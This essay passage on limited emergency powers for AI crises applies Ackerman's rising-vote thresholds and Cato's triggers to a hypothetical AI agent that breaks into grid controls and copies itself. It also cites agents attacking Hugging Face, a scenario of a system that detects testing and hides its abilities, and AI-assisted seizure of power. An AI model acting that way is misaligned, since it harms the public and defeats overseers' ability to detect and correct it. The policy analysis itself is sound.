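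There are good objections to the concern that AI could help someone seize power. Present systems can write software and break into computers, but they can't patrol a city, and robots are much less advanced. Armies and ministries also change slowly, for the same reasons that hospitals do. If several companies supply the AI systems, a plotter would have to corrupt or defeat more than one of them. And an AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript.

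The last of these depends on who decides what the system will refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train their models not to help with coups and to audit them for hidden loyalties, and they want several institutions to have access to the most powerful systems. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were a rough version of the first idea. Those limits held because one company was willing to lose a large customer, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said he wants an "AI-first warfighting force".

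Emergency plans for AI could reduce this danger or increase it. A secret national project to reach superintelligence first would give a few people exclusive access to the most powerful systems, and its urgency would be a reason to skip the audits. A halt would let soldiers and workers keep the power to refuse for longer, and Sanders could use that argument for his ban with people who don't believe AI threatens extinction. But a halt that exempted the authority enforcing it, or its members' armies, would create the same exclusive access, so supporters would have to make sure the ban applied to governments too.

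## Emergency powers with limits set in advance

Limits on emergency powers, like rules that bind the people who enforce a halt, are easier to write before anyone holds the power. A legislature that feared both the technology and its own government could decide before a crisis what would count as an AI emergency, what officials could do during one, and when they would have to stop.

### Votes that get harder to win

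In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed emergency powers for terrorism with limits set in advance. He feared that politicians would respond to each attack with more repressive laws. He didn't think defenders of civil liberties could refuse all emergency measures, because frightened voters would applaud anyone who ignored their objections. He wanted to allow the measures briefly and make them hard to extend.

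Under Ackerman's plan, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session, or two weeks at most if it wasn't. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority voted to continue it for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 per cent of the vote, the two after that 70 per cent, and any later extension 80 per cent. A governing party could win the first vote alone but would soon need opposition votes, so a president who might want more time would have a reason to use the powers carefully. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to hold most of the seats on the oversight committees and to see every document immediately.

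Ackerman's rule reverses the American default. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency continues unless Congress can override a veto, so Trump's border emergency continued even though both houses voted against it. Under Ackerman's rule, it would have ended because neither house had voted for it.

Turkey's emergency of 2016 gives a rough idea of what the rising thresholds could do. Parliament approved it that July, with 346 of its 550 members, or 63 per cent, in favour. The same support would have been enough for the extension requiring 60 per cent but not the one requiring 70, so the emergency would have ended around the turn of the year. Instead it lasted until July 2018, and in April 2017, while it was still in force, Turks voted on constitutional changes that gave Erdoğan much wider powers. The rule would not have protected the people his government dismissed in the first months,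 and a president with that much influence over the judges might have ignored it.

Ackerman designed his plan to calm panic after an attack, and he thought that attacks like those of September 2001 would not threaten the state's existence. The plan therefore suits incidents like the break-ins of 2026 better than superintelligence. Other lawyers distrusted the whole idea. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge's (2004) reply, opens by observing that the season for "talk of leaving the Constitution behind" had arrived. Anyone who shares their distrust will worry that a written procedure makes declaring an emergency look respectable. Permissive emergency clauses were associated with more unlawful declarations during the pandemic, but Ackerman's plan is much stricter than most emergency clauses.

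### Rehearsed rules and speed

Rules take time to follow, which is the usual complaint about such limits, but they can also catch the fatal mistakes people make under pressure. Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, opened *In Case of Emergency* (2009) with two nurses who rushed in to give his daughter a transfusion while she lay in a coma. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from her chart. Then they swapped and read both again, even though seconds mattered.

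Holmes was answering lawyers who said that law constrains a president in a crisis. He argued that rules also let a team practise together and leave people free to improvise where a case is unusual. He cited a study in which infections in Michigan's intensive care units fell by two-thirds within three months after the units introduced a five-step checklist.

The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry similarly argues in The Rumpus' *Emergency Thinking* (2011) that "thinking and emergency action are deeply compatible". Her book *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), which Bonnie Honig summarises in *Three Models of Emergency Politics* (2014), describes how strangers trained to restart a heart act at once when someone collapses, without looking for an authority. It also describes communities in Saskatchewan that sign contracts setting out who will bring what to a flood or fire, so that they don't all arrive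 with shovels and no rope.

These examples show that rules needn't slow a response, but nurses have given many thousands of transfusions, while people have dealt with only a handful of serious AI incidents. Holmes accepts that responders facing something unprecedented should drop rules that get in their way, but he treats novelty and urgency as separate. For urgent threats, people need rehearsed instructions such as "always wash your hands". For new threats that leave time to think, they need rules about how to decide, such as "get a second opinion before major surgery". Ackerman's votes are rules about how to decide, and they don't delay the first response because they come after it.

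### Four reforms for an AI emergency

In October 2026 the Cato Institute applied this thinking to AI in an article about state governors. It called for an objective trigger, meaning that a technical body independent of the company involved would have to find that something specific had happened, such as an AI system disrupting the power grid. A rise in public anxiety or a laboratory's warning that nobody else had examined would not be enough.

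The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short time, such as 14 days. It would also expire after a fixed period, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The law would list the powers a governor could use in an AI incident. The Cato Institute would leave out the most sweeping powers, such as commandeering property and suspending unrelated laws.

That last exclusion needs careful drafting, because the danger in an AI incident may come from a program on a company's computers, and officials may have to order the company to switch it off. The list should therefore include that order explicitly, so that nobody has to argue during a blackout about whether it counts as taking property.

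### Triggers and plans for AI

AI companies already use a kind of advance trigger. In a 2024 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky described "if-then commitments", under which a company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a given dangerous capability. People can agree on such a promise without agreeing on when the capability will arrive. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025.

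A company's promise doesn't cover what the government will do. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked through three scenarios for the American government: a system that escapes control after a company lets it automate research, the theft of a powerful model, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons. They recommend regular interviews with company researchers, a whistleblower hotline, government auditors inside the companies, written triggers and regular drills. If there are warning signs of a runaway system, they want the government to halt its development, secure the model and call in experts within 48 hours.

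Their plan is precise about how it begins but doesn't set out how it ends. They expect the president and senior security advisers to decide what happens after those 48 hours, and they think the United States would probably nationalise advanced AI development. Nationalisation would be the kind of sweeping plan Scott feared, even though a sensible checklist would have led to it.

Governments may also lack the skills to use the powers they hold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should ask what they would need to be able to do across many possible crises, since nobody can predict which will come. Britain ranked influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020 and then faced a virus that people spread without symptoms. The paper lists 65 capabilities, such as cutting off the computers an AI system runs on, and presents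 scenarios of four types, including one in which somebody uses AI to concentrate power.

They rated only 13 of the 65, with at most two ratings each, and they treat the results as an illustration. They judged that a competent government could improvise only one of the 13 during a crisis. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a single gap could make the rest useless. Even if these ratings are inaccurate, an order to shut down an agent achieves nothing unless officials can find out where it is running.

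China has gone further than most countries in fitting AI into ordinary emergency management. Zhang and colleagues explain that Chinese law divides an emergency into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security on a list for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Technical guidelines issued that September define four levels of severity and ask companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs. Most existing rules concern content and cybersecurity, so Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks as well.

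This gives China the levels, duties and rehearsals of a limited emergency power, but nobody outside the government could vote down an extension or enforce an expiry date.

### A blackout from trigger to expiry

Suppose a company's AI agent gets into the control systems of two electricity suppliers in winter and cuts off 400,000 homes. The governor can open shelters and send out generators under ordinary disaster law, which covers a blackout whatever caused it. The governor can't use the special AI powers until the independent finding is made.

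The table combines the Cato Institute's reforms with Ackerman's thresholds in a state with 40 senators. It leaves out the lower house, which would vote in the same way.

| Day | What happens | What could have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The blackout begins | |
| 1 | The company reports the incident to the state, as California's law requires within 24 hours when lives are at risk | |
| 2 | The technical body finds that the agent caused the blackout and still has access; the governor declares an AI emergency | A finding that something else was to blame |
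| 12 | 30 senators approve the emergency for 60 days | 20 senators, or no vote by day 16 |
| 72 | The technical body finds two copies of the agent still running; 26 senators approve 60 more days, with 24 needed | 17 senators |
| 132 | Nobody has found a copy for six weeks; the governor gets 25 votes, with 28 needed, and the emergency ends | It did end |

During those 130 days the governor could order the company to suspend the agent, make data centres cut off its copies, require everyone involved to keep their records, and have engineers run the grid by hand. The governor could not ban other AI systems, take over the company or restrict where people go. The governor also could not let the emergency lapse and declare it again the next day, because Ackerman would lower the threshold only as slowly as it had risen.

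The agent's copies would probably be on computers in other states or countries, where a governor's orders don't apply, so the country would need a federal version of the governor's powers. Under a similar law that Congress passed in 2015, the energy secretary can give orders to electricity companies for 15 days if the president finds a "grid security emergency", and the president has to renew the finding to extend them.

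That law does not provide for a vote in Congress, and it authorizes orders to electricity companies, not AI companies. Its definition of an attack on the grid's computers also requires a "malicious act". METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a test would score them, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that this was not malicious. Legislators clearly had not imagined an attacker without malice, and whoever writes a trigger for AI emergency powers today will make similar mistakes. A trigger based on the damage and its technical cause would avoid this one.

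### A danger with no visible trigger

In the first scenario in Wasil and colleagues, a company lets its system run more and more of its research until few of the staff understand the experiments. The system seems helpful and can detect when people are testing it. Outsiders would notice the danger only once it was too late to act, so a trigger that depends on visible harm, such as a blackout, would fail.

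Auditors inside the company and tests for dangerous capabilities would give earlier warning, but a system that hides its abilities can pass a test. A better rule would require a company to stop unless it can show that its model is safe. This rule puts the burden on the developer and doesn't depend on a visible event. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a dangerous threshold. But a rule that applies every day is ordinary regulation, so legislators should pass it in the ordinary way, as Amodei proposes for his waiting periods. Enforcing it requires no emergency power.

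Officials may also refuse to act on a trigger that everyone can see. Honig contrasts Scarry's well-drilled communities with the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, which the American government met with indifference until protesters forced it to pay attention. Limits on emergency powers do not help when a president denies that there is an emergency. A law could partly address this by requiring the technical body to send its findings to the legislature as well as the executive.

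### A danger faster than any legislature

The July attack on Hugging Face was over before any legislature could have debated it. Under the rules above, the executive could have acted first and the legislature could have voted later.

Emergency powers are harder to use against harm that is over within hours, before a governor has heard of it. Only an automatic response works at that speed, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. A data centre could cut off any agent that tried to copy itself to outside computers, and a person could review the decision the next morning. A false alarm would mean losing a few hours of work. If no one can recover from the first failure, as the one-try argument holds, even the fastest emergency powers would come too late, and people would have to rely on rules that apply before anyone builds the system.

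### Rules that change when they bind

Anthropic published the first if-then policy in September 2023 and promised to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. According to Zhang and colleagues, it cited collective action problems: a company that stops alone bears the whole burden while its rivals carry on. Mengesha and colleagues say that under the new policy, any slowdown depends on rivals taking measures that others can verify.

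Anthropic's reason is a reasonable one. If the most careful company stops and the others don't, the technology may arrive just as soon from less careful people. Anthropic also delayed training its next model in November, so it had not given up pausing altogether. But the original promise was useful because outsiders could count on it even when it became hard to keep, and the company could cancel it on its own. METR's policy director, whom Zhang and colleagues quote, saw the change as another sign that society was unready for an AI catastrophe, and worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow unnoticed. Other companies have done less. Twenty companies signed commitments in Seoul in May 2024 that included publishing a safety framework, and eight have not kept them.

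Putting the policies into law helps only if the law also controls how they change. California's law, already in force when Anthropic revised its policy, makes large developers follow the safety plans they publish, but it lets them change a plan if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A stricter law could require a regulator to review any weakening before it took effect, or forbid weakening a rule once a model was close to the threshold.

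Governments also ignore or rewrite their own rules. Congress long ignored its duty to review emergencies, and Orbán widened Hungary's emergency clauses. Ackerman thought his plan had no chance as an amendment to the US Constitution, so he suggested an ordinary statute, which a frightened Congress could quickly repeal. Pennsylvania's 21-day limit is safer because voters put it in the state constitution.

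He took some encouragement from the Roman Republic, where consuls could name a dictator in a crisis but could not name themselves, and the dictator had to leave within six months. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, and none stayed past the limit. But the office had been out of use for 120 years when Sulla marched on Rome with his army and revived it in 82 BC. He took it with no time limit, and Caesar later made himself dictator for life. The six-month rule had worked while other Romans were strong enough to enforce it. Scott attached much the same condition to representative institutions.

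### Which plans could fit

The New Republic's plan to put government directors on company boards comes closest to having such limits, since it already has an expiry date and requires reports to Congress. It would still need to rest on a specific finding rather than an estimated 5 per cent chance of extinction, require a vote in Congress within weeks rather than after a year, and drop its permission to defy the Supreme Court.

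Amodei's law and the temporary half of Sanders and Casar's bill could use the same procedure. Congress could pause the most advanced training for six months and require new evidence and a larger majority for each extension. Sanders might object, with some justification, that this would let a minority of senators restart a race that could kill everyone. Rising majorities favour whatever was happening before the emergency, which is the right bias for detaining suspects but not obviously for building superintelligence. Congress could instead let a simple majority extend the pause and reserve the rising thresholds for powers over people, such as searches and detention. The permanent ban would not fit this procedure, but it is an ordinary law and needs no emergency power. The Genesis Mission doesn't use emergency powers either.

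Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence are if-then commitments among companies, and they have the same weakness as Anthropic's old promise. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept automatic triggers and inspectors, but a treaty that lapsed after two months without a vote would defeat their purpose. They might accept one that its members had to renew every ten years, though an expiry date couldn't undo the bombing of a data centre.

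Aschenbrenner's Project fits these limits worst. An opposition-led committee with access to every document would solve part of the secrecy problem. But if Congress refused to renew the Project after its first two months, the companies would already have merged their research, and China would have known for two months that a race had begun.
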